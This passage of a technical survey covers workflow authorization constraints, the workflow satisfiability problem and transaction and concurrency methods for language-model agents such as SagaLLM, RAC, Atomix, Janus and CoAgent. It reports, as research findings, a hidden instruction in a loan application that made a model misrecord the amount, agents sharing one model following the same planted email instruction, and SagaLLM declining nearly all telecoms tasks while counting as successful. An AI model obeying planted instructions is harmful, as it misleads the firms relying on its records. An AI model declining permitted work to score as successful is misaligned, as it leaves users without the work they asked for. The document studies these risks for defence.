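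*The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, 1999) presents a system for specifying and enforcing rules about who may perform each step of a workflow. In its main example, a clerk prepares a check for a tax refund, two managers each approve or reject it, a third manager collects the decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids the check. Workflow products of the time could assign steps to roles such as "clerk" or "manager", but couldn't express a rule that two steps need different clerks. Programmers had to write such rules into the code for each step, which made the rules hard to manage.

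Bertino and colleagues wrote the rules as logical statements instead and sorted them by when software can check them:

- Static rules can be checked before the workflow starts, such as a rule that at least three roles must take part.
- Dynamic rules depend on what happens during the run. For example, a clerk whose attempts at a step have failed more than four times may not try again.
- Hybrid rules allow a partial check in advance. If two different managers must approve and only one has permission, the workflow can't succeed. If there are enough managers, the system still has to make sure during the run that the same one doesn't approve twice.

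Before the workflow started, a planner worked out who could perform each step, and it could revise the plan if a step failed. Crampton (2005) objected in *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* that the planner's work grew exponentially with the number of steps, and that the planner required the steps to run in a single fixed order. A fixed order doesn't suit a purchase, for example, where the goods may arrive before or after the invoice.

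Crampton's example was a purchase with six steps. The person who approves the order must be senior to the person who created it. The creator must also sign for the goods, which is called binding of duty because it ties two steps to the same person. The creator may not prepare the payment. Together, the last two rules create an unwritten rule that whoever signs for the goods may not prepare the payment. With a few more rules, it becomes hard to tell just by reading them what they jointly forbid, or whether the purchase can still be completed.

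### The workflow satisfiability problem

The workflow satisfiability problem asks whether there is a way to finish. In the notation of *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016), it has four inputs:

- S is the set of steps.
- U is the set of users.
- A is the set of pairs (s, u) in which user u may perform step s.
- C is the set of constraints. For example, (s, s′, ≠) means that different users must perform s and s′, and (s, s′, =) means that the same user must perform both.

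A plan π assigns one user, π(s), to each step s. It is valid if (s, π(s)) is in A for every step and π satisfies every constraint in C. The problem is to determine whether a valid plan exists.

Consider a workflow with three steps, request, approve and pay, and three people. Ana may request and pay, Ben may request and approve, and Cem may approve. The requester may neither approve nor pay, so C contains (request, approve, ≠) and (request, pay, ≠). The permissions alone allow four plans:

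| Request | Approve | Pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Ana | Invalid: Ana pays for her own request |
| Ana | Cem | Ana | Invalid: Ana pays for her own request |
| Ben | Ben | Ana | Invalid: Ben approves his own request |
| Ben | Cem | Ana | Valid |

The workflow is satisfiable, but only if Ben makes the request. Ana is also allowed to make it, and Ben or Cem is then allowed to approve it. But the workflow gets stuck at the last step, because only Ana has permission to pay and the requester may not do so.

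Crampton listed three checks that a system could run before letting someone perform a step. It could check whether she has permission, whether she would break a constraint given who performed the earlier steps, and whether the workflow could still finish if she went ahead. Ana's request passes the first two. For the third, the system treats the request as a step that only Ana can perform and looks for a valid plan. It finds none, so it refuses her. With this staff, Ana can never use her permission to make requests.

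Crampton let designers decide whether to require a yes to the third question. Some researchers had considered overriding a constraint when a workflow gets stuck. Here, that would mean letting Ana pay for her own request, which the constraint exists to prevent. Refusing her at the start does much less harm, since Ben can make the request instead.

### How hard it is to find a plan

With three people and three steps, anyone can check every plan by hand. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed plan is easy to check, but no known method always finds a valid one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is this hard even if the only rules are that certain pairs of steps need different people.

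The proof uses graph colouring, the known hard problem of colouring a set of points with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. If each point becomes a step, each colour a person, and each link a rule that two steps need different people, a valid plan is a valid colouring. A fast method for workflows would therefore also solve graph colouring quickly.

This result also reveals a gap in Crampton's work. He said that a system using his fast test could guarantee that every workflow would finish, but the test compares steps only two at a time. Suppose four steps need four different people, and the company has only three, each allowed to perform any step. Any two steps can be given to different people, so the system lets someone perform the first step and then refuses everyone who asks to perform the second.

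Wang and Li pointed out that the hard cases in their proof have far more steps than people, while real workflows usually have few steps and many people. They therefore asked how the difficulty grows if the number of steps, k, stays small. If the only rules are that certain steps need different people, any step that at least k people may perform can be assigned last, because the other steps use at most k − 1 people and someone will be left. The search only has to cover steps with fewer than k permitted people. For a workflow with five steps, that is at most 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, however large the company is, compared with 10¹⁵ for trying every assignment of 1,000 employees.

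Problems with this kind of shortcut are called fixed-parameter tractable. Wang and Li showed that this problem remains fixed-parameter tractable if the same person must also do certain steps, but probably not if companies can define any relationship they like between people, such as "in the same department" or "has no conflict of interest". Trying every plan may still be acceptable for a short workflow.

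Later work found more rules that keep the problem tractable, such as Crampton's rule that an approver must outrank the requester. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (2012) showed that the problem is tractable with such rules if the diagram of who outranks whom is close enough to a tree.

### When someone is away

A valid plan can also fail because someone is ill or leaves. The valid plan for Ana, Ben and Cem needs all three, so a single absence stops the purchase. Wang and Li call a workflow resilient if it can still finish no matter which t of its people are absent. They distinguish three cases: people may be absent from the start, drop out during the run and stay away, or come and go.

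If people can drop out partway through a workflow, the choice of who performs the early steps can determine whether the rest can be completed. In an example from Wang and Li, two steps need different people. Alice may perform either, Bob only the first, and Carl only the second. If Alice performs the first step and Carl then leaves, nobody can perform the second. It is better to have Bob perform the first step, because either Alice or Carl can then perform the second.

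Checking for this kind of resilience is believed to be even harder than finding a plan, because the system has to prepare for every possible sequence of absences. Binding of duty can make resilience impossible, because if the same person must perform two steps and she leaves between them, the workflow can't finish. Wang and Li suggested letting her delegate the second step. The company would then have to decide whether her delegate counts as her when it applies the other rules.

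### Different identities and independent judgment

A constraint like (request, approve, ≠) only checks that the requester and approver have different names. It protects the company if the names belong to people who judge independently and are unlikely to conspire. Wang and Li recognized that two employees may be married, for example, which makes collusion much more likely. They therefore wanted companies to be able to require that two people have no conflict of interest, even though this made the problem harder to solve.

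The assumption is weaker still for AI agents. A company can give a requesting agent and an approving agent separate names, credentials and permissions while running both on the same language model. The agents would satisfy the constraint, but they might misread an invoice in the same way or follow the same instruction hidden in an email. They could do this without the coordination that two employees would need to commit fraud together.

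Suppose two reviewers each miss one bad request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one bad request in 100. If they always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches nothing extra, and one bad request in ten gets through. A quorum of five approvers has the same weakness if all five run on one model.

Two agents on the same model may still disagree, because they may have different instructions and information, and even identical agents can answer the same question differently. Separate credentials are useful whatever the model, since an agent that can't reach the payment system can't make a payment even if someone has tricked it. These credentials limit what each agent can do alone, but the approval step is also supposed to add a second judgment.

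Agents can also influence each other. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, a theoretical preprint with a worked example but no field test, Parisel (2026) proposes mapping which agents can affect which others. Two agents may be linked if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as running both ways, because an agent that hands out a task also reads the reply. The map can show that a requesting agent has a way to influence its approver, even though their permissions are separate. Some influence is unavoidable because an approver has to read the request. Parisel counts only links above a risk threshold that the company sets, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

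A company could require the requester and the approver to run on different models. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) showed that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for rules about which group each person belongs to. A rule about models has this form if agents are grouped by the model they run on. The rule wouldn't guarantee independence, since different models may have learned from much of the same text, but it would rule out the most obvious overlap.

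The new rule could also stop a workflow from finishing. If Ana, Ben and Cem are agents, and Ben and Cem run on the same model, it eliminates the only valid plan. The company would have to move Ben or Cem to another model or bring in another approver, such as a person.

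## Transactions for language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

A step can fail even when a permitted person or agent is available to carry it out. The supplier's system can crash halfway through a fully approved order, for example. By the 1990s, database researchers had worked out how to recover from such failures, but their methods relied on a programmer who knew the steps in advance and could write a compensation for each one. In 2024, researchers began adapting these methods to agents that choose their steps as they go.

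### Undo and replay

GoEX (2024), an early proposal by Shishir Patil and colleagues, argued for letting people undo an agent's actions and for limiting the damage an agent can do. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues note in *Atomix* (2026) that both depend on what the tools support.

Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal, already gave companies another kind of protection. As Arslan (2026) explains in *Janus*, these engines write each decision to a log before starting the action it calls for, and replay the log after a crash. Suppose the laptop workflow crashes just after the budget agent has reserved the money. The restarted program reads the result of the reservation from the log and moves on to the order without reserving another $48,000.

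The log must also include the model's answers, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Arslan gave a model the same 50 loan applications twice, with the same instructions and settings, and the second time it extracted different data from one of them. A workflow that asked its model again after a crash could therefore switch plans partway through.

Replay restores the program's record of the steps it has completed, but it doesn't undo them. If the supplier rejects the order, a programmer must already have written the code that releases the $48,000. If the crash comes after the supplier accepts the order but before the engine records the acceptance, the engine will send the order again, and only an idempotency key will stop the supplier from treating it as new.

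### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents. In this system, a language model drafts a plan and revises it until the user is satisfied. The system then turns the plan into a saga, with a compensation for each step. The paper's example is a trip that needs a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home, all for under $5,000. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order, and then replans.

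Language models tend to lose track of earlier facts in a long conversation, so SagaLLM keeps three kinds of record outside the model. The first is the data, such as the bookings. The second is a log of every step, with its inputs, its results, the model's reasons and the way to reverse it. The third records which steps depend on which others, and under what condition. In the laptop example, the email depends on the order, which depends on the reservation. If the supplier backs out, the system can follow these links to find the steps to reverse.

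Separate agents check the work. Some check one agent's output, such as whether a hotel booking covers every night of the trip. Others compare the outputs of different agents, checking, for example, that the train leaves after the flight lands. The system corrects minor failures and triggers compensation for serious ones.

Chang and Geng argue, partly from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that a model can't reliably check itself. The appeal to Gödel is weak because the theorems concern what formal systems of arithmetic can prove. If they did prevent a language model from checking its own schedule, they would also prevent a second language model from checking it. The practical argument is better, because a checker that works from a short list of facts has less to keep track of.

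Their tests, from March 2025, used four planning problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark they had created. In one, a family has to get everyone home for a 6:00 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner. The turkey needs four hours in the oven, someone must stay in the house while it cooks, and the airport is an hour away. At 1:00 p.m., the father reports that his flight will land at 4:00 instead of 1:00. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 revised the schedule and broke four rules in its instructions. It left the oven unattended, cut the airport drive to 30 minutes, allowed 90 minutes for side dishes that take two hours, and moved dinner to 6:30. OpenAI's o1 followed all the rules but added a half-hour traffic delay that was not in the problem.

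SagaLLM uses separate agents to check travel and cooking, each with very little context. When the delay occurs, the system returns to the last saved state and combines the old rules with the new facts before rescheduling. This single worked case illustrates how a model can drop a rule it was given, but it can't establish how often SagaLLM prevents this. It also tests only planning, since nobody had booked anything and compensation meant removing entries from a schedule.

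### Compensating from a log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare SagaLLM with their own method in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, but SagaLLM's published code failed when they ran it. They wrote to its authors, got no reply, and repaired the code themselves. They added the part that starts SagaLLM's second phase, updated its prompts for a newer version of LangGraph (a popular framework for building agents), and fixed errors in the code its model generated. Their SagaLLM results all come from this repaired version, and the original might have done better or worse.

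Under RAC, the agent chooses its own steps, and a layer of software between the agent and its tools logs each call before it runs, then marks it as completed or failed. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, and then prompts a language model to suggest another tool that might do the same job. If neither works, RAC uses the log to work out which steps depended on which, and compensates for all of them, starting with the latest. It then reports what it has reversed to the agent, so that the agent doesn't, for example, charge a customer a fee for a change that has been undone.

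RAC needs a record of which tool reverses which. A developer can list the pairs, or a tool's provider can state them in a label that Perera and colleagues propose adding to the Model Context Protocol. If neither does, a language model guesses the pairs, as it did in most of their tests. The rollback follows fixed rules, but it may still run the wrong compensation if a pair is wrong.

If RAC finds no compensation for a step, it treats the step as having had no lasting effect. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless steps, such as printing text on a screen, wouldn't cause errors, and they acknowledge that it needs more work. This assumption is wrong for the warehouse email. Unless the model sends a correction, RAC would cancel the order and release the money but do nothing about the email, and the warehouse staff would keep clearing their shelves.

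The first tests used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The success rates are misleading because an agent can succeed either by finishing a task or by declining it and leaving everything as it was. On the telecoms tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but completed the task in only 2%, declining nearly all the rest. RAC succeeded in 99% of runs and completed the task in 99%. RAC used 176,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure model use) per task, against 100,000 for SagaLLM.

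On five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions listed what could go wrong, a plain LangGraph agent succeeded in all 15 runs, so these problems didn't require special recovery software. SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens per problem, because it plans for many failures in advance, and RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000. (The paper gives two different results for RAC on one of these problems, three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.)

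Perera and colleagues then added three problems involving failures that the description didn't mention. They ran each problem three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.4. Each pair of figures below gives the successes with Gemini, then with GPT.

| Unannounced failure | Plain agent | Agent told to recover from failures | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
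| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

SagaLLM did badly when a failure took it outside its plan, because it kept replanning. On the second problem, with no limit on tokens, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

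The third problem is the most like the laptop order, since the agent must cancel two successful bookings after another one fails. RAC did this in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none of three with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination, but with so few runs it could also be chance.

### When Atomix lets an effect happen

RAC starts work after a step has failed, by which time an email may already have gone out. Atomix, which Mohammadi and colleagues first posted as a preprint in February 2026, also controls when an effect may happen in the first place. A small piece of code called an adapter sits around each tool, and every call goes through it. The orchestrator groups calls that belong together into a transaction, which passes through four stages:

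1. **Recording.** Each call gets a number, and the numbers only go up. The adapter notes every resource that the call reads or changes, such as the laptop budget.
2. **Sealing.** Once all the calls have returned, the orchestrator closes the list. If a tool later produces another read or effect, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Checking.** Atomix waits until no earlier work can still affect any resource on the list.
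4. **Settling.** The transaction commits or aborts.

The check in the third stage is the commit rule. A transaction T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T touched.

Here e(T) is the highest number among T's reads and effects. Each resource has a frontier, a number that the orchestrator may raise to n only once every transaction on that resource numbered below n has committed or aborted. T's own number isn't below e(T), so T never waits for itself. Sealing has to come before the check, because otherwise T could pass and then touch a resource that Atomix hadn't checked.

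How Atomix treats an effect depends on whether it can delay the effect and whether it can reverse it:

| Type of effect | When it happens | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | At commit | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Immediately | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Irreversible, such as an email | At commit | Atomix discards it |

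When Atomix delays an effect, it tells the agent that the action is waiting, so the agent can carry on with its other steps.

### The laptop order under Atomix

Suppose the manager has already approved the laptops, so the rest of the purchase can run as one short transaction that doesn't hold up other purchases while waiting for her decision. Reserving the money is call 6, placing the order is call 7 and emailing the warehouse is call 8, so e(T) is 8. The reservation and the order are reversible and happen immediately, though reversing the order costs $500, while Atomix holds the email.

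If the supplier rejects the order, Atomix aborts the transaction, releases the $48,000 and discards the email.

If the supplier accepts, the orchestrator seals the transaction and Atomix checks three resources: the budget, the supplier's order book and the warehouse's inbox. Suppose another agent read the budget in call 5 and is still deciding whether to buy $5,000 of chairs. The budget's frontier can't pass 5 until that agent finishes, so the laptop transaction and the email wait. If the agent decides against the chairs, the frontier rises to 8 and the email goes out.

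If the agent buys the chairs, the balance that the laptop transaction read is out of date, so Atomix aborts the transaction and retries it. Atomix drops the email, cancels the order, which costs the company $500, releases the reservation and starts again with a balance of $55,000. That is still enough for the laptops, so the company places the same order again. The retry happens because Atomix checks only whether the budget has changed, not whether it still covers the purchase.

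### Several irreversible effects

The company could avoid the wasted $500 by labelling the order as irreversible too, so that Atomix would hold it until commit. But Atomix would then be holding effects on two different systems, and it can only release them one after the other. If the supplier accepts the order and the mail server then rejects the email, the purchase is partially committed. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effect went out and which failed.

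To release both effects or neither, Atomix would need both systems to take part in something like two-phase commit. Ordinary mail servers and most web services don't support this, and software running above them can't add it. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that sagas, Temporal and other systems have the same limit. This limit matters more when a workflow has two pivots, like the non-refundable laptop order and installer booking.

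The pivot rule also requires the laptop order to come before the email. Atomix's published algorithm releases held effects in the sequence the agent requested, so it would break the rule if the agent requested the email first.

### How Atomix did in tests

Mohammadi and colleagues tested their prototype, Atomix, on the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if the agent finished it without leaving duplicates or leftover effects. With faults in 30% of calls, Atomix cleanly finished 17 of 30 tasks, or 57%. Six other methods, including saga-style compensation, cleanly finished between 0% and 7%. They chose the fault rate to stress the system, not to estimate how often tools fail in practice. The model itself probably caused some of the failures, since Atomix finished only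 six of ten tasks when there were no faults.

Checkpoint replay, which saves the workflow's state and resumes from the last save, finished 16 of the 30 tasks (53%), statistically tied with Atomix. The two were also tied in a larger test with faults in 10% of calls, where Atomix finished 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay finished 61.

The choice of method mattered most when a call took effect but its reply was lost. When this was the only fault and it affected 10% of calls, Atomix finished 63% of tasks, checkpoint replay finished 57%, and the others finished between 20% and 43%. When the only fault was some calls arriving twice, an agent with no protection did as well as the rest.

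Atomix prevented unwanted emails better than checkpoint replay or sagas in one test. In 500 runs, the transaction failed or lost out to another plan, so its email should not have gone out. Atomix released none of these emails. Checkpoint replay released 200 because it repeats calls when it resumes, and sagas released 400 because they act first and compensate later. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix held back only the unwanted ones.

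Two other methods also released none of the invalid emails. In try-confirm-cancel, a tool makes a provisional booking and then confirms or cancels it. The other method combined locks, a log and rollback. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is easier to set up because it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 50 and 30 for these two methods. In a test that combined faults, competing agents and emails, three simpler methods tied with Atomix, though one made agents wait longer, one rejected more work and one needed more code. Mohammadi and colleagues tested versions of all these methods that they wrote for the comparison, not commercial products.

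The results also depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled email, Atomix released 300 of the 500 invalid emails. When adapters listed too few of the resources that a call touched, 66 of 200 runs ended with conflicting changes. The Model Context Protocol's labels don't mark irreversible steps, so whoever writes the adapter has to identify them. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions, and it blocked them only when the researchers added a separate check.

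### Restating the four guarantees

Database researchers expect four guarantees from a transaction. Two are the ones that Gray described, now called atomicity (all or nothing) and durability (committed effects survive a crash). The others are isolation and consistency, which means that the transaction leaves the data obeying the rules. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, a preprint from August, redefined all four for agents:

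- **Atomicity:** an agent's effects become visible only if all the required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise the system rolls them back or compensates for them where it can.
- **Consistency:** the outcome must fit the task and the evidence, even if the agent takes a different route each time.
- **Isolation:** agents working at the same time must not interfere with each other beyond what a stated policy allows. This covers their prompts and memories as well as their data.
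- **Durability:** the results, the evidence for them and the information needed for recovery must survive outside the model's context.

The first two are weaker than the originals. A refund compensates for a charge but doesn't undo all of its effects, because the customer still saw the charge on her statement. A database can check a rule such as "the balance may not fall below zero" exactly, but deciding whether an outcome fits the evidence takes judgment.

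Sun and colleagues' prototype partly replaces that judgment with a calculation. A small language model measures how probable a piece of generated code is with and without the agent's evidence. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, so the agent tries again. The system discards failed attempts, so they never reach the agent's memory or files.

They tested this on 104 data analysis tasks. Their agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0% when both used Alibaba's Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. On one group of tasks, their agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in memory, which suggests that isolating them helps.

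These tasks took place in the agent's own workspace, where undoing a failed step only means discarding some files. Sun and colleagues call their system "ACID-compliant", after the initials of the four guarantees, but they haven't shown that it meets those guarantees in harder cases, because their tests included no payments, emails or crashes.

### Evidence before effect

A company may also have to prove that it followed its own rules. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness will have to record events automatically from December 2027. An ordinary log can miss a payment if the program crashes after making the payment but before recording it. An attacker who has taken over the program can also make it write a false record.

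Janus, which Arslan described in September 2026, writes each proposal, each decision about it and each reviewer's answer to a signed log, chained by hashes like the one in Fatmi's system. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, Janus delays the tool's effect until the record of the decision is safely on disk. The software that decides may use only what is in the log, so an auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can repeat every decision without rerunning the model and check whether it followed from the recorded facts.

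To test whether the log survives crashes, Arslan killed the coordinating program at every step of a set of test workflows, 225 times in all. Each time, the workflow resumed and ended as it would have without the crash. In a separate 72-hour test, he killed and restarted the program that writes the log 81,033 times without damaging the log.

Arslan also ran a simulated lending desk with 50 invented loan applications and a limit of €5,000, using Google's Gemma 4 model to make recommendations. When the model's instructions included the limit, it approved no loans above it, so Janus had nothing to block. When only the company's policy included the limit, the model approved six loans above it, including one of €15,000 for solar panels. An agent without Janus paid out all six, while the agent with Janus refused them. Arslan notes that the refusals came from a simple check on the amount, and that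 the agent without Janus would also have refused the loans if it had the same check. Janus added a record of each refusal that an outsider can verify.

In the lending test, Janus recorded the decision and relied on the agent's software to obey it. The test did not use the part of Janus that holds effects back, so a program that ignored a refusal could still have made the payment.

The checks also depend on what the agent declares. One loan application for €40,000 contained a hidden instruction that made the model record the amount as €4,000. The model declined the loan for another reason, but when Arslan reran the test with every loan approved, Janus paid out €4,000. A log can look correct even when the decision behind it was wrong. While preparing the experiment, Arslan found that Janus could accept a person's approval of a payment of 100 as approval for a payment of 1,000,000, and that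 its audit reported no errors in the records.

Anyone who holds the log's signing key can write a false history that passes every check. Arslan has designed a defence, in which outsiders would keep copies of the log's latest hash, but he hasn't built it.

Writing the record first also means that if Janus crashes while releasing the laptop order, its log shows that it was about to send the order but not whether the supplier received it. Janus then sends the order again. It has an idempotency key for the order in its own records but doesn't pass it to the tool, so the supplier could receive two orders for 40 laptops.

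## Agents that act at the same time, 2026

The safeguards described so far mostly protect a single workflow from crashes and failed steps. But a company may run several workflows on the same accounts, and two purchases can conflict even if every step in each succeeds.

Suppose the budget agent reads a balance of $60,000 and spends a minute working out whether the company can afford $48,000 of laptops. During that minute, another agent reads the same balance for a $15,000 order of monitors. Each agent finds enough money for its own order and reserves it, so together they reserve $63,000 from a balance of $60,000.

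### Lost updates and write skew

Leslie Lamport's happened-before order describes the mistake precisely. One event happened before another if information about the first could have reached the second. This is possible if the same agent did both in that order, if a message or a shared record carried the information, or if a chain of such links connects them. Events with no link in either direction are concurrent, whatever the clock shows. The monitor agent may decide half a minute after the laptop agent has reserved its money, but the two decisions are concurrent because the monitor agent is using a balance it read before the reservation, and neither decision took account of the other.

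The damage depends on how the company stores its budget. If it keeps a single balance, the laptop agent changes that balance to $12,000 and the monitor agent then overwrites it with $45,000. The accounts no longer show the laptop reservation, so a third agent could spend the same money again. Database researchers call this a lost update.

If the company instead keeps a separate record for each reservation, the agents don't overwrite each other's data. Each agent totals the existing reservations, finds none, and adds its own. Both records are accurate, but their total exceeds the spending limit. This is called write skew, and it is harder to catch because no single record has two competing versions.

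A set of concurrent runs is serializable if the agents could have produced the same result by running one after another, in some order. If the laptop agent goes first, the monitor agent finds $12,000 left and stops. If the monitor agent goes first, the laptop agent finds $45,000 left and stops. Either result is serializable, but making both purchases, for a total of $63,000, is not. If the company cares which purchase is made, it needs a separate rule.

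Serializability is the strictest form of isolation, and databases also offer weaker forms that run faster. Under read committed, a transaction can read another transaction's changes only after they are committed. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction started, and it can't commit if another transaction has since changed a record it is trying to overwrite. This level prevents lost updates but allows write skew.

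### Locks, restarts and slow reasoning

Databases have two classic ways to make transactions serializable. Under two-phase locking (unrelated to two-phase commit), an agent takes a shared lock on each record before reading it and an exclusive lock before changing it, and keeps its locks until it commits. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same record, but an exclusive lock blocks all other agents. In the budget example, both agents hold a shared lock on the balance, and each waits for the other to release its lock before it can write. The database has to break this deadlock by undoing one agent's transaction and restarting it.

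Under optimistic concurrency control, each agent works without locks and keeps its changes private until it is ready to commit. The database then checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If the laptop agent commits first, the monitor agent fails this check and starts again with a balance of $12,000.

Both methods suit transactions that last milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may reason for minutes, so its locks block others for that long and a restart throws away minutes of paid work. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole code repository, so they have more records to lock and are more likely to fail the check. A change to a running server can't stay private until commit, because it takes effect immediately.

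On tasks designed to conflict, Lyu and colleagues found that two-phase locking deadlocked 0.81 times per run and was only 4% faster than running the agents in turn. Optimistic concurrency control restarted an agent 0.95 times per run, was slower than running the agents in turn, and used 83% more tokens.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found much lower costs in 900 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a repeat with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking raised costs by at most 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude. An optimistic method cost about the same as no protection. But in one of the three workloads, both methods discarded the reviewer's edit in every session, so the costs there don't include doing the review again. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini that did count repeated work, each failed attempt required about one extra generation. If a tenth of attempts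 failed, token use rose by about 11%. Restarts therefore add little token use when conflicts are rare, but Lyu and colleagues had chosen tasks in which conflicts were very likely.

The budget problem has a simpler solution, because the agent doesn't have to hold a lock while it reasons. It can take as long as it needs to decide, then ask the accounts database to reserve $48,000 only if at least that much remains. The database checks the balance and subtracts the money in one short step, and it refuses whichever request comes second. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues want outside services to accept conditional requests like this, in *Tracking State Footprints* (2027), a paper for next year's volume of a database journal. This approach only works if someone can write the condition down, which is much harder when an agent has picked a supplier after reading 20 quotes and a page of delivery terms.

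### How CoAgent handles a conflict

Lyu and colleagues use the model's own judgment for such cases. In their main example, a faulty update has left several online services running a bad version of their software. One agent has to repair them, and another has to make a trial copy of one service. The copy will later receive some of the customers. The repair agent lists the affected services before the trial copy exists, and the second agent reads the version number before the repair. Both report success, but the trial copy is running the bad version.

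CoAgent, their system, sits between the agents and their tools and works as follows:

1. It gives each agent a rank at the start. The result should match what the agents would have produced by running in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent leaves out changes by agents that rank after it.
3. Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent's change arrives late, CoAgent can undo the later-ranked changes and reapply them in the right order. Each tool therefore needs a way to reverse what it did.
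4. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one. The model decides whether the change affects its plan and, if so, redoes only the affected steps.
5. An irreversible step, such as an email or a payment, waits until every earlier-ranked agent has committed.

Notices go only from earlier to later ranks because two-way notices could continue forever. If one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x, every correction by one would prompt a correction by the other.

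In the trial-copy example, the second agent received a notice when the repair went through and changed one setting. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran in turn, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with optimistic control. With no coordination, it took 31.8 seconds but left the wrong version in place.

Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from two benchmarks, one of office work and one of server repair, and wrote a second task to conflict with each. They ran each pair ten times with DeepSeek's v4 flash model. Without coordination, 13% of runs ended correctly. Compared with running the tasks one after the other, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 15% more tokens, and came within about 5% of the success rate. Because the researchers built the conflicts by hand, the test measures how well CoAgent resolves conflicts but not how often real agents have them.

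### When the model decides that a conflict is harmless

Asking the model avoids unnecessary restarts, because many changes don't matter. Atomix would restart the laptop purchase after any change to the budget, whereas a model could determine that a $5,000 chair order leaves enough for the laptops, and continue.

The drawback is that the guarantee now depends on the model. CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that each agent judges every notice correctly, and in five of the 100 trials an agent did not. If those trials were independent, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%, but they weren't fully independent because they repeated ten pairs of tasks. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes.

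A wrong judgment is also hard to find afterwards. If the monitor agent dismisses a notice that the balance has fallen to $12,000, it keeps its $15,000 reservation and reports success. The same agent makes the plan and judges the notice, so a misunderstanding that led to a bad plan may also lead it to dismiss the warning. The agent also lacks the authority to dismiss some changes, such as a new price on an order that a manager has already approved.

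Mraz and colleagues argue that guarantees must come from ordinary, predictable software, whatever the model does. They would still let an agent repair its own plan, but software would check the outcome against stated rules before accepting it. With a rule that reservations may not exceed $60,000, the software would catch the monitor agent's mistake. It would catch the bad trial copy only if someone had written a rule that trial copies must match the live service.

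### S-Bus checks what each agent read

*S-Bus* (Khan, May 2026) describes a server that rejects conflicting commits without asking the model whether the conflict matters. Agents fetch shared records through the server, which logs the version each agent received. When an agent tries to commit a change, the server compares the log with the current versions. If another record the agent fetched has since changed, the server rejects the commit and the agent has to read again. The server logs each fetch before sending the record, so when a commit arrives, the log already includes every earlier fetch.

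The agents don't have to declare what they read, but they can use information without fetching it. In coding tests with GPT-4o-mini, agents fetched only 26.1% of the records they relied on in the same step they used them, and remembered the rest from earlier in the conversation. The log also keeps earlier fetches, but Khan still estimates that it covers less than 70% of what agents use. If another agent told the monitor agent that $60,000 was available, S-Bus would have no fetch to check, and both reservations could go through.

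Khan also had four agents design the parts of a data system together in 80 runs. When S-Bus counted outdated reads without blocking them, 590 of 639 commits relied on an old version of another agent's part. When it rejected such commits, none of the 638 it accepted relied on an old version. S-Bus used the same log to count and block outdated reads, so this test can't show how many it missed.

Preventing outdated reads also didn't reliably improve the work. In 600 runs where each agent wrote to its own record, the results were coherent whether the agents had fresh or outdated information. In 180 runs where all the agents wrote to the same record, a language model judged every result with S-Bus to be contradictory, compared with 85.6% without it. The results were worse with S-Bus because it preserved every agent's contributions, even when they disagreed. Khan recommends S-Bus only where each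 agent writes to its own record.

### Tools that change or vanish mid-task

An agent's tools can change while it is reasoning, as well as its data. In the June paper on verified detection, Khan defines four failures that concurrent agents can have:

- **Stale generation:** an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent commits work based on the old value.
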